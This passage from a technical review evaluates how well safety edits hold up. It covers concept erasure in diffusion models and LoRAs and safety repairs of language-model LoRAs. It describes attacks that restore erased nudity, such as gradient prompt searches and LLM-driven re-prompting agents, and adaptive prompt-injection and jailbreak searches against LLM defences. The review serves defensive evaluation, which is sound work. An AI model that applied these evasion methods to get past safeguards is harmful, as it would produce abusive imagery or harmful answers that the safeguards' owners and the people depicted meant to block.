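Training moves the unsafe prompt's embedding towards t. Two other losses keep safe embeddings close to where they were and move the word "nudity" towards the empty prompt. Training takes 90 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The headline attack success rate is 0.52 percent on that model. It is an average over four fixed sets of prompts from SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. Ahn and Jung also ran white-box attacks. The table compares the share of prompts that succeeded, in percent:

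| Edit | Fixed prompt sets | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.0 | 95.8 | 35.1 |
| UCE | 23.6 | 67.6 | 25.7 |
| ESD | 15.4 | 60.6 | 18.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4 | 19.7 | 6.2 |
| DES | 0.5 | 18.3 | 5.8 |

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against DES on 18.3 percent of prompts, about 35 times the headline rate. Ahn and Jung report an average of 6.47 percent across their four white-box attacks, but a real attacker would pick the most effective one. The learned embeddings also look weaker here than in the tests by Lu and by Weng. They produced nudity only 35.1 percent of the time on the unedited model, so a low rate for them against an edited model partly reflects a weak attack.

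DES is still a considerable improvement. It had the lowest UnlearnDiffAtk rate of the eight defences in that comparison and did little harm to ordinary pictures. Its FID was 15.4, slightly better than the unedited model's 16.6, while AdvUnlearn's was worse, at 18.9.

The abstract gives an attack success rate of 9.47 percent for FLUX.1, a newer model with more than one text encoder. The results table gives an average of 8.86 percent over the four fixed prompt sets, compared with 56.4 percent for the unedited model. Both figures support the claim that DES helps on newer models, but the fixed prompts are an easier test than UnlearnDiffAtk on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

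DES would be of little use for a shared LoRA. It edits the text encoder, and anyone who downloads the LoRA already has the base model's original encoder. Even someone who downloaded a whole model protected by DES could replace its encoder with the public one.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, edit the cross-attention weights instead. Most such edits add a correction to the matrix W. Sun and colleagues multiply W by an orthogonal matrix P, which rotates all of the layer's outputs together and leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged. In its simplest form, the edit looks for the rotation that minimises

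‖PWC₁ − WC*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖²

The columns of C₁ are the embeddings to erase, those of C* are their anchors, and those of C₀ are the embeddings to preserve. As with UCE, the solution has a closed form.

With a hardening loop like RECE's added, the edited model produced nudity for 5 percent of the I2P prompts, 1 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts and none of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 52, 63 and 98 percent for the unedited model. The loop made little difference to ordinary pictures, raising FID from 38.3 to 39.7. In the same comparison, AdvUnlearn blocked about as many prompts but degraded ordinary pictures much more, with an FID of 57.2.

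The two adversarial sets are benchmark prompts, and the main comparison includes no prompts optimised against the edited denoising network. A method can score perfectly on these sets and still fail under an adaptive attack. Sun and colleagues report a rate of zero for AdvUnlearn on both sets, but UnlearnDiffAtk got past it on 19.7 percent of prompts in Ahn and Jung's tests.

There is also a theoretical reason to try learned embeddings against this method. A rotation can always be reversed, so it destroys no information in the layer's output. If an attacker can find an embedding c′ for which Wc′ = PᵀWc, the edited layer gives its original response to the erased concept c:

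PWc′ = PPᵀWc = Wc

Such an embedding may not exist for all layers at once. Searching for one is the natural way to find out how close an attacker can get.

### When an attack does worse than no attack

A low attack success rate can mean that the edit is strong or that the attack is bad. Tae and colleagues provide clear examples of bad attacks. They took 95 I2P prompts likely to produce nudity and made three pictures from each, using six edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on FLUX.1-dev. They then applied UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion, in percent of pictures with explicit nudity:

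| Edit | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 23.9 | 16.5 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 1.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

With Concept Ablation, the original prompts produced explicit nudity in about 30 of 285 pictures, but they produced none after UnlearnDiffAtk or P4D optimised them. If a paper reported only the attack results, Concept Ablation would look perfectly robust to both attacks, even though unmodified prompts could still produce nudity. The edit had not removed the concept either, since a short fine-tune brought it back in 38.3 percent of pictures.

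Attacks often scored below the original prompts. For nudity, this happened in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and edit on Stable Diffusion and 2 of 18 on FLUX.1-dev. For violence, it happened in 18 of 36 combinations across the two models.

An attacker always has the option of submitting the original prompt. For any prompt set, then, the share on which the attacker succeeds with at least one of the two versions satisfies

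success with either ≥ max(success without the attack, success with the attack)

For Concept Ablation, the combined figure cannot be lower than the rate without an attack. The attacks' 0 percent means only that two searches failed, which is not evidence that the edit is robust.

An optimised prompt could do worse than the original for several reasons. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D optimise for better noise predictions, which need not produce an image that a nudity detector will flag. The new tokens may weaken the words that made the original prompt work, and the search can also get stuck. The attacks did work when the target was an artist's style. After ESD had erased Picasso's style from Stable Diffusion, a style classifier listed him among its top three guesses for 6 percent of pictures made without an attack. The rate rose to 40 percent with UnlearnDiffAtk, 50 percent with P4D and 70 percent with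 Ring-A-Bell.

An attacker with more access can still use any prompt that works with less, so a lower success rate with more access is another sign of a poor search. In Ahn and Jung's results for Safe-CLIP, a retrained text encoder, fixed Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 65.4 percent of the time, but the white-box version of the attack succeeded only 51.6 percent of the time.

An erased concept can still be recoverable by other means after two searches fail to recover it. In an example from Lu and colleagues, neither textual inversion nor UnlearnDiffAtk could recover an erased church, but it reappeared when they kept the prompt and seed and added extra noise during generation.

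### What carries over to an edited LoRA

The results for UCE and the cross-attention version of ESD are the most relevant to *LoRAShield*, which also edits cross-attention. In Lu and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion both succeeded most often against these two methods. *LoRAShield*'s use of synonyms and antonyms should help against searches that produce ordinary words, but not necessarily against computed inputs.

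The fixed MMA-Diffusion prompts in Chen and colleagues' evaluation are a somewhat better test than most static attacks. *LoRAShield* does not change the text encoder, so an attacker who uses only the encoder, as MMA-Diffusion does, learns nothing from the edited file. Ahn and Jung's results are consistent with this, since the MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell rates for UCE and ESD are identical in the fixed and white-box tests. UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion use the denoising network and can adapt to the edit, but Chen and colleagues ran neither against an edited LoRA.

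A LoRA's small size limits how much an edit can change. The following bound is not from any of these papers. Before and after the edit, the LoRA's correction to each matrix has rank r at most, so the difference between the two has rank 2r at most. In an embedding space with n dimensions, that leaves at least n − 2r independent directions in which the edited layer responds exactly as it did before. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers with two such matrices each, so at least

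n − 32 · 2r = n − 64r

directions are unaffected in every layer. With n = 768 and r = 8, that is 256 directions. At rank 128, which Chen and colleagues used, the bound guarantees nothing. An attacker without the original LoRA cannot calculate these directions, but a gradient search might find them. Only an experiment can show whether any of them leads to a nude picture.

Someone who downloads the edited model lacks the unedited one, which P4D normally uses for comparison. They could still run UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion, which need only reference pictures of the target concept, because the public base model can generate those pictures.

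A LoRA makes the attacker's task harder in one way, because the picture has to show both the target concept and the owner's face or style. An embedding that restores nudity may also override the trigger word, so that the picture shows a stranger. The published success rates for whole models count any nude picture, so they could overstate the danger to the LoRA's owner. An attacker could optimise for the likeness too, but the published rates do not show how well that would work.

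Optimisation also takes time. Tae and colleagues report that their prompt attacks took up to about 52 minutes per prompt on a high-end graphics card. Going by Hawkins and colleagues' estimate, someone with enough photographs of the owner could often train a new LoRA in less time. Optimised attacks matter most when photographs are hard to get, or when one attacker finds a working prompt or embedding and shares it with others who have the file.

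A platform could try to harden the edit before publishing the LoRA. RECE's approach looks the most practical because its formulas are quick to compute and it works on the same kind of layer. The published file would still have to fit within rank r, and every round of hardening adds directions that the edit must correct. A low-rank LoRA might not have enough rank to correct them all, or might lose some of the owner's likeness to make space for the block.

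## What changes when the attacker can keep re-prompting?

An edit that blocks 98 percent of pictures can still fail against someone who makes 50 of them. In the most direct test on edited image models, a language model revised each prompt based on the resulting pictures. Within 100 pictures, this method produced nudity for 98 percent of the prompts, compared with 27 percent when each original prompt was tried once.

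An attacker can rerun the same prompt with a new random seed, reword it, or use earlier images to guide the rewording. A new seed helps only if the prompt sometimes gets past the safety edit, but a new wording may get past it even if the old one never would.

### Success by chance

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

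1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past the safety edit, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the edit doesn't weaken between attempts.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this formula for attacks on language models, but warn that it may not describe attacks that adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. They also tested plain repetition. Llama 2, an older open language model, refused all 50 of their harmful requests when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, a second language model scored at least one response as a success for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some responses were incoherent and checking 100 responses per request gives an automatic judge more chances to be wrong.

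The other half of the requests never succeeded, and the formula can't show why. Every request may have had the same small chance of success, with half failing by bad luck, or some requests may have had almost no chance.

### New seeds and new wordings

The difference matters a great deal for an edited image model. Here are three imaginary edits, each of which lets through 2 percent of pictures overall. The last two columns give the chance of at least one success, in percent:

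| How the failures are spread | 50 seeds, one random prompt | 50 random prompts, one seed each |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 2% of the time | 64 | 64 |
| 10% of prompts work 20% of the time, the rest never | 10 | 64 |
| 2% of prompts always work, the rest never | 2 | 64 |

In the last row, an attacker who retries the same prompt gains nothing, because if the first picture fails, the next 49 will too. An attacker who changes the prompt each time does as well as in the first row.

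Let p_i be the success rate of prompt i over random seeds, and let p̄ be the average of these rates. If an attacker picks one prompt at random and tries it with k seeds, the chance of at least one success is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over the prompts. If the attacker picks a prompt at random for each of k tries, the chance is 1 − (1 − p̄)^k, which is never smaller, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between making a new request on each try and repeating one request.

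The last column assumes that the prompts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chance of success. Fifty paraphrases that differ by a word or two tend to succeed or fail together.

There is good evidence that success rates vary this much between prompts, though it comes from language models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed repeated attacks with 159 harmful requests. The formula fitted each request individually. For most models, however, the average over all requests rose much more slowly than the formula predicts with a single p, because some requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt and needed very many attempts. One small model, Llama 3 8B, had no such requests, and every request eventually succeeded.

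The published results for *LoRAShield* don't show which row of the table applies. The roughly 10 flagged pictures out of 500 from the edited 3DM LoRA on DreamShaper could come from ten prompts that each worked once, or from one prompt that works with every seed, which an attacker would much prefer.

A test can separate these cases if it varies prompts and seeds independently and reports the results for each prompt. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on language-model jailbreaks, suggests a second useful measure, the share of requests for which all k attempts succeed. For 50 attempts, that share would be almost zero in the first row of the table and 2 percent in the last row, where it equals the share of prompts that succeed at least once.

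Testing with few seeds can also miss prompts that rarely work. A prompt that works once in 100 pictures has less than a 10 percent chance of working in a test of ten, but an attacker who makes 500 pictures with it will almost certainly succeed. Chen and colleagues made only one picture for each adversarial prompt.

### A language model that revises the prompt

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called BEAP that needs no access to the model's weights. It starts from a prompt that describes the erased concept. A language model writes ten rewordings, and the edited image model makes one picture from each. Automatic scorers rate the pictures for nudity, fit with the original prompt and visual quality. The language model sees some of the rewordings with their scores and writes ten more. The search runs for at most ten rounds, or 100 pictures.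 The language model also gets a list of ordinary words whose embeddings, computed with a separate text encoder, lie close to the concept.

They tested five edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the 200 prompts from the I2P collection most likely to produce nudity. They checked the results with a detector not used in the search. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded and includes UnlearnDiffAtk, the gradient-based prompt search from the previous section, for comparison. The last column counts only pictures that also passed the thresholds for quality and fit.

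| Edit | Original prompt, one picture | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP | BEAP, good pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | – | – | – |
| UCE | 6 | 60 | 99 | 28 |
| MACE | 12 | 22 | 97 | 42 |
| Receler | 26 | 70 | 99 | 55 |
| ESD | 46 | 61 | 95 | 69 |
| SPM | 46 | 68 | 99 | 72 |

ESD and SPM, which adds a small adapter to the model for each erased concept, had barely reduced nudity on these prompts even before the attack. The results for UCE and MACE are more informative because both had blocked most of the original prompts, yet both failed almost every time within 100 pictures. Receler's adversarial training didn't protect it either.

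It is less clear that BEAP succeeds because it learns from the pictures. If UCE's 6 percent were the chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 99.8 percent without any learning. Measuring the effect of feedback would require a comparison with 100 pictures from rewordings written without it, which the main results don't include. Successful searches against SPM took 1.7 rounds on average, so at least 29 percent of them succeeded without any feedback, in the first round, before the language model had received any scores. Whether feedback helps hardly matters for judging if the block holds, but it does matter for choosing a test, because a large, varied set of rewordings written without feedback might reveal most of the same failures with less effort.

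Komaei Koma and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on an object, the golf ball. After Receler had erased it, none of 50 prompts containing the words "golf ball" produced one, but 92 percent of searches did when each could try up to 100 revised prompts. A zero success rate on plain prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often repeated re-prompting will succeed.

### Agents that design their own tests

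BEAP always searches in the same way. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, let language models choose the method of attack as well. Their system, STACE, runs in rounds:

- One agent proposes an idea for bringing the erased concept back, drawing on summaries of published research and on the results of earlier rounds.
- A critic judges whether the idea is new, feasible and detailed enough, and the first agent revises it. By default they go through this twice.
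- Another agent turns the idea into a program, repairs it if it crashes, and makes ten pictures with the edited model.
- A detector checks the pictures. NudeNet looks for nudity, and a model that can interpret images looks for everything else.
- A last agent writes up what happened for use in the next round.

The attack was limited to ten rounds, or 100 pictures, per concept. Xue and colleagues estimate the language-model fees at about 8 cents a round, so a full run costs less than a dollar.

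They first tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten concepts erased, one at a time, by a light version of ESD. For comparison, they made 100 pictures per concept with each of five other methods. These are some of the results, as the percentage of pictures that showed the erased concept:

| Concept | Prompts written by GPT-5 | Indirect descriptions | Ring-A-Bell | STACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 0 | 32 | 56 | 90 |
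| Mickey Mouse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Superman | 0 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Nudity | 7 | 38 | 84 | 67 |
| Violence | 2 | 28 | 54 | 20 |
| Average of all ten | 12.6 | 37.5 | 48.9 | 51.1 |

The two cartoon and comic-book characters best show why this kind of test is useful. STACE brought them back in about a fifth of its pictures, although the edit seemed to have removed them when tested with prompts from GPT-5 or indirect descriptions such as "Disneyland mouse mascot".

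STACE's average lead over Ring-A-Bell is only 2.2 points, much smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average of 45.9 for Ring-A-Bell, but the ten figures behind it average 48.9. STACE also did worse than Ring-A-Bell on nudity and violence, the concepts that matter most for a safety edit. An agent that invents its own tests is therefore useful alongside known attacks, but it is a poor replacement for them.

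Xue and colleagues then applied STACE to six erasure methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, SPM, EAP and SalUn. Here they counted an idea as successful if at least one of its ten pictures showed the concept. By that measure, 68 percent of ideas succeeded against the light ESD edit and against SPM, 59 percent against EAP, 57 percent against UCE, 50 percent against SalUn and 34 percent against MACE. Longer ESD training cut the share to 39 percent, so the main comparison probably understates how well erasure can work. On SDXL, a larger image model, 32.5 percent of ideas succeeded against the light ESD edit.

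STACE never brought back Superman after MACE, or Superman or Mickey Mouse after UCE. In the other cases it usually succeeded early. Against the light ESD edit, it brought back eight of the ten concepts in the first round, before it had any results to learn from. The other two, Mickey Mouse and Superman, took two and four rounds. The debate between agents may contribute little, since removing the critic lowered the share of successful ideas only from 68 to 63 percent, and adding a round of criticism lowered it to 62 percent.

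The programs could change how a picture was generated as well as what the prompt said, so the results don't measure prompting alone. They fairly represent what someone who downloads the model could do, but overstate what someone could achieve just by typing prompts. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For dogs after the longest ESD training, half of the ideas exposed the concept, yet only 30 percent of the programs are listed as having run successfully. Perhaps some programs made pictures before they crashed.

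### Static and adaptive attacks on language models

The clearest measurement of how much attackers gain by adapting comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they chose and adjusted their attacks for each defence, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the 12.

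Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an assistant will read. For many of the injection defences, the attack was an automated search similar to BEAP. One language model proposed new wordings, another scored the results, and the best attempts went into the next round, up to a limit of 800 attempts. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with success rates in percent:

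| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers for detecting injected instructions. MELON reruns the task with a dummy request to check whether the model still takes the same actions. The medians leave out searches that never succeeded.

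MELON and PIGuard would have had perfect scores against the fixed attack, which is a single standard template. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence also had a perfect score against it, yet the adaptive search got past the model 75 percent of the time. An attack this weak can't show that a defence works, and neither can weak synonyms in tests of image edits.

Knowing how the defence works also helps the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent with it.

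Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each one, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75 percent. The crowd did better partly because of its size, since the search was run only once on each scenario. A popular LoRA also has many downloaders, and if one of them found a prompt that worked and posted it, the rest could use it.

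### How far the lesson carries over

All 12 defences protect language models, and none edits an existing LoRA. Many of the successful attacks were written to look like system messages, or presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete first. These attacks have no counterpart in image generation because an image model's text encoder doesn't follow instructions in this way, so the 90 percent figure doesn't predict how well an edited LoRA would withstand attacks.

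The explanation for the failures applies better to safety edits. Three of the defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) change the model's weights by training on examples of attacks, so they are the most similar to a safety edit. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2 percent attack success rate on a fixed benchmark, but the adaptive search reached 96 percent against it and 100 percent against the other two. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise to new ones. *LoRAShield*'s five synonyms are also a very small fixed collection.

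The results for DES and UCE show the same gap for edits to image models, though its size depends on the edit and the attack. A near-zero result on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence in either field that an edit will withstand re-prompting, and Chen and colleagues' adversarial tests of an edited LoRA provide no stronger evidence.

### Hosted services and downloaded files

A defender can fairly object that these attacks assume nobody limits the attacker's attempts. BEAP needed about 32 pictures per prompt on average, and Komaei Koma and colleagues say they did not model rate limits or throttling. A company that runs the model on its own servers can count attempts, slow down suspicious users and close accounts. If each try has an independent 2 percent chance of success, cutting a user off after ten tries instead of about 50 lowers the overall chance from 64 percent to 18 percent. An attacker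 with several accounts can regain some of those tries, but each account takes time to set up and leaves a trace.

None of this applies to a LoRA on someone's own computer. If a picture takes five seconds to generate, eight hours of unattended running produces 5,760 pictures, and a detector such as NudeNet can sort them by morning. If one try in a thousand succeeds, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 99.7 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the success rate would have to be under about one in 110,000, which is far too low to measure in a test with 500 pictures.

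Loss of image quality is a more substantial defence, but it also weakens with repetition. A service loses customers if its pictures are poor, while a downloader can discard any number of bad ones and keep the best. In the BEAP tests, requiring a good picture cut the success rate against UCE from 99 to 28 percent. The 28 percent counts prompts that worked within 100 pictures, and a downloader can generate more than that.

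For a portrait LoRA, the p in the formula is the chance that a single picture shows both the target concept and the owner's face, which may be much lower than the chance of nudity alone. A low p gives more protection when the number of tries is limited, and a platform could limit tries by offering such LoRAs only through its own generator, not as downloads.

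## Do safety edits to language-model LoRAs withstand jailbreak prompts?

Safety edits to language-model LoRAs only partly withstand jailbreak prompts. They can restore most refusals of openly harmful requests, but jailbreaks still succeed much more often. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026), the only evaluation described here that tried automated jailbreaks, reports that 28 to 38 percent of them succeeded after the edit, compared with 8 to 16 percent of openly harmful requests.

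Developers train aligned language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Adding a LoRA can weaken those refusals, and the edit tries to restore them without losing the skill the LoRA was trained for, which is a different problem from the one *LoRAShield* addresses. Arazzi and colleagues also assume a different attacker, who types harmful prompts into a model that an operator has already combined with the edited LoRA. Unlike someone who downloads a portrait LoRA, this attacker can't change the merging ratio or swap the file.

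### How harmless training weakens refusals

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, trained a LoRA for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model, on about 50,000 harmless instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. With the LoRA, the model complied with 86.7 percent of harmful test requests, up from 3.0 percent without it.

This compliance rate counts every response without a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", so it includes useless or harmless answers. GPT-4 rated the responses 2.25 on average, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). A LoRA trained only on 100 harmful examples had a similar compliance rate, 95.8 percent, but a harmfulness rating of 4.66.

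The damage depends heavily on how the LoRA was trained. In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the same chat model on Alpaca with a lower learning rate, and it complied with only 25.2 percent of harmful requests. Hsu and colleagues saw a rise of only about 3 points with the newer Llama-3-8B. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the effect of harmless data so inconsistent that they mixed in harmful examples to produce the damage reliably.

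*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes this kind of damage, which is in the weights, from a jailbreak, which interferes only while the model is answering. There is therefore no particular reason to expect an edit that repairs the weights to stop a jailbreak that already worked on the original model.

### Projecting the update

*SLDR* (2026) lists several types of repair for a model after fine-tuning, including further training on a little safety data and intervening while the model answers. The edits below change only the finished LoRA.

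Safe LoRA starts from two public versions of the same model, one aligned and one not. For each layer it computes

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

and treats V as a record of what alignment training changed. It then projects the LoRA's update ΔW onto the directions in V. The exact projection and the faster version that Hsu and colleagues use by default are

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ and C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The edit replaces ΔW with CΔW only in layers where the two point in sufficiently different directions, meaning that their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ:

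⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / ( ‖ΔW‖_F · ‖CΔW‖_F ) < τ

If V is square, the inverse in Ĉ exists only when V is invertible. Ĉ then equals the identity matrix, so the exact projection should change nothing. Hsu and colleagues don't discuss this. The matrices they edited in Llama-2-7B are square, yet they report that the exact version restored safety, which might be due to numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix.

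The faster version does change the update. It multiplies each direction by σ²/‖V‖_F, where σ is the strength of that direction in V, so it isn't a true projection. If V has only one direction, with strength 0.1, C keeps a tenth of the update along that direction and removes everything else. If alignment changed the weights only slightly, the edit nearly deletes the LoRA from that layer.

In one experiment, projecting every layer of the LoRA trained on 100 harmful examples reduced compliance from 95.8 percent to 3.0 percent, the original model's rate. A general quality score also returned almost to its original value (6.34, against 6.31). Deleting the whole LoRA would have done the same. That LoRA had no useful skill to lose, so the experiment can't show whether the edit preserves one.

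The Alpaca result is more informative, because compliance fell from 86.7 to 6.7 percent and the quality score rose from 5.06 to 5.62. However, the editor has to decide how many layers to project. Hsu and colleagues projected 7 layers when 10 percent of the training data was harmful, 18 at 30 percent and 34 at 50 percent, but someone who receives a finished LoRA doesn't know how much of its training data was harmful.

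### Deleting layers or shrinking parts of them

Safe Pruning LoRA deletes suspicious layers of the LoRA outright. It measures how far each layer i moves when projected, using a projection matrix P_i built from the same two models:

d_i = ‖ΔW_i − P_iΔW_i‖_F

It then rescales this distance using the spread of distances across layers:

u_i = (s_max − s_min)/IQR(d) · (d_i − average d)

Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances considered, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In their main experiments, Ao and colleagues delete the ten layers with the highest u. The rescaling doesn't affect which layers are deleted, because it uses the same constants for every layer and so keeps them in the same order. A layer's distance grows with the size of its update, so the method is likely to delete the layers that the LoRA changes most, whether or not those changes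 are harmful.

CSULoRA is gentler. It finds the main output and input directions of V, enough to account for 95 percent of its squared size, and builds projections P_L and P_R onto them. These split ΔW into four blocks: one inside both sets of directions, two inside only one set, and one outside both. The edit keeps the first block, ΔW_LR, and shrinks the others:

ΔW* = ΔW_LR + Σ_b ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b), with λ_b = E_b / (E_LR + 0.05·E_total)

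E_b is the squared size of block b, and E_total is the sum over all four blocks. The edit is the exact solution to a problem that penalises both change to the LoRA and whatever lies outside the first block. If the first block holds 10 percent of the total and the other three hold 30 percent each, then λ is 0.30/0.15 = 2, and the edit keeps a third of each of those three. λ never exceeds 20, so the edit keeps at least 1/21 of every block. A singular value decomposition then fits the result back into a file of the original rank, as in *LoRAShield*.

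The following results are for LoRAs trained on a useful task plus harmful examples. Hsu and Ao each used 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used 1,000 harmful examples and 19,000 that taught the model to follow detailed instructions. Compliance rates are percentages, and the last column gives the skill score for the original model, the LoRA and the edited LoRA.

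| Edit | Model | Compliance, original | Compliance, LoRA | Compliance, edited | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B | 3.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 | 34.0, 50.7, 49.8 |
| Safe LoRA | Llama-3-8B | 6.4 | 20.6 | 10.3 | 28.7, 49.4, 49.0 |
| Safe LoRA | Gemma | 2.1 | 93.3 | 32.4 | 32.4, 50.0, 46.5 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 25.3 | 6.9 | 21.9, 31.0, 30.9 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | Gemma-7B | 9.3 | 70.5 | 25.6 | 23.6, 32.6, 34.3 |
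| CSULoRA | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.7 | 60.6 | 1.7 | 73.6, 83.0, 79.2 |
| CSULoRA | Gemma-3-4B | 2.5 | 48.9 | 1.4 | 76.5, 84.4, 85.8 |

All three edits restored many refusals, and most reduced skill only slightly. CSULoRA caused the largest loss on Llama-3.2-3B, where it erased 3.8 of the 9.4 points gained in training. Safe LoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA left compliance at a quarter or more on the older Gemma models.

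Ao and colleagues don't say which harmful requests they tested, which makes their numbers harder to interpret. The original Llama-2 model complied with 5.2 percent of requests in this experiment but 15.5 percent in another, so the test conditions evidently differed.

### Translating the whole file

To develop Neural Weight Translation, Arazzi and colleagues trained LoRAs in eight fields, such as medicine, law and chemistry, with ten datasets for each field. They trained each LoRA twice, once on the field's data alone and once with safety examples mixed in. They then trained a neural network to convert the weights of the first version into those of the second. The network can convert a new LoRA without any training data, but each base model needs its own network.

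The translator combines a cautious network, T_c, with an aggressive one, T_a. A third network looks at simple statistics of each LoRA matrix W, such as its average and size, and chooses a mixing weight g between 0 and 1:

W_edited = (1 − g)·T_c(W) + g·T_a(W)

The cautious network mostly preserves the skill but leaves more harmful answers. The aggressive network restores more refusals on most of the models, but it makes LoRAs from different fields almost identical and lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by an average of 23 points.

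Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the combined translator reduced compliance with harmful requests from about 70 to 13 percent, averaged over three automatic judges. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 3.7 points on average and by 8.8 at worst. LoRAs trained with safety examples from the start complied with 1.4 percent of harmful requests, and their accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

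These base models had no safety training, so the translator has to add refusal behavior from scratch, which is harder than removing whatever suppresses existing refusals.

Arazzi and colleagues argue that a fixed projection can't do this for every LoRA. They computed the change from each unsafe LoRA to its safe version, and the average cosine similarity between changes from different fields was only 0.028. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a LoRA and its own safe version had a similarity of only 0.207. Most of the change may therefore have little to do with safety, and it could hide a small safety component shared by all fields. The researchers acknowledge that a projection covering several directions might work, but expect it to need more directions for each new field.

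### The same edits in other hands

The edits look much less reliable when other researchers test them. The figures are compliance rates before and after each edit, in percent:

| Edit | Test by its developers | Test by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Test by Arazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 45.5 → 8.8 | 60.6 → 62.1 (Llama), 48.9 → 4.0 (Gemma) | 71.4 → 53.7 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 25.3 → 6.9 | 60.6 → 52.3 (Llama), 48.9 → 50.2 (Gemma) | 54.1 → 46.8 |
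| CSULoRA | 60.6 → 1.7 | – | 54.1 → 43.6 |

CSULoRA removed 97 percent of harmful compliance on Llama in its developers' test and 19 percent in Arazzi and colleagues' test. The tests used different models, training data and judges, and researchers presenting a competing method have little incentive to tune older ones. Arazzi and colleagues also ran Safe LoRA on models without safety training, a use it wasn't designed for, although they gave it the safe version of each LoRA as a reference. Even so, Safe LoRA failed on one model and succeeded on another within the same study, so an operator can't assume its default settings will work.

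Arazzi and colleagues also tested the translator on 14 public LoRAs from Hugging Face, some of them built to remove refusals. After translation, 12 became safer, though often only modestly. Over 1,000 misuse prompts, the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2 to 34.9 percent. It fell from 63 to 16 percent for one LoRA that gives risky financial advice, but rose by 4 and 6 points for two others. On individual prompts, 207 responses changed from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful.

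### Open requests and jailbreaks

Most of these results come from tests with plain prompts, in the sense used for image models, so they don't show whether the edits withstand jailbreaks. CSULoRA's compliance rates come from AdvBench, a set of openly worded harmful requests, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues leave broader adversarial tests to future work. Hsu and colleagues used requests from 11 prohibited categories, such as malware and fraud. Neither they nor Ao and colleagues report testing an edited LoRA with jailbreak prompts.

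Arazzi and colleagues went further. Their results, averaged over seven models, are in percent. The first two columns use a safety classifier called Llama Guard, and the last gives the range across all three judges:

| Test | Unedited LoRAs | Translated LoRAs | Translated, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 67.1 | 12.2 | 11.5–16.3 |
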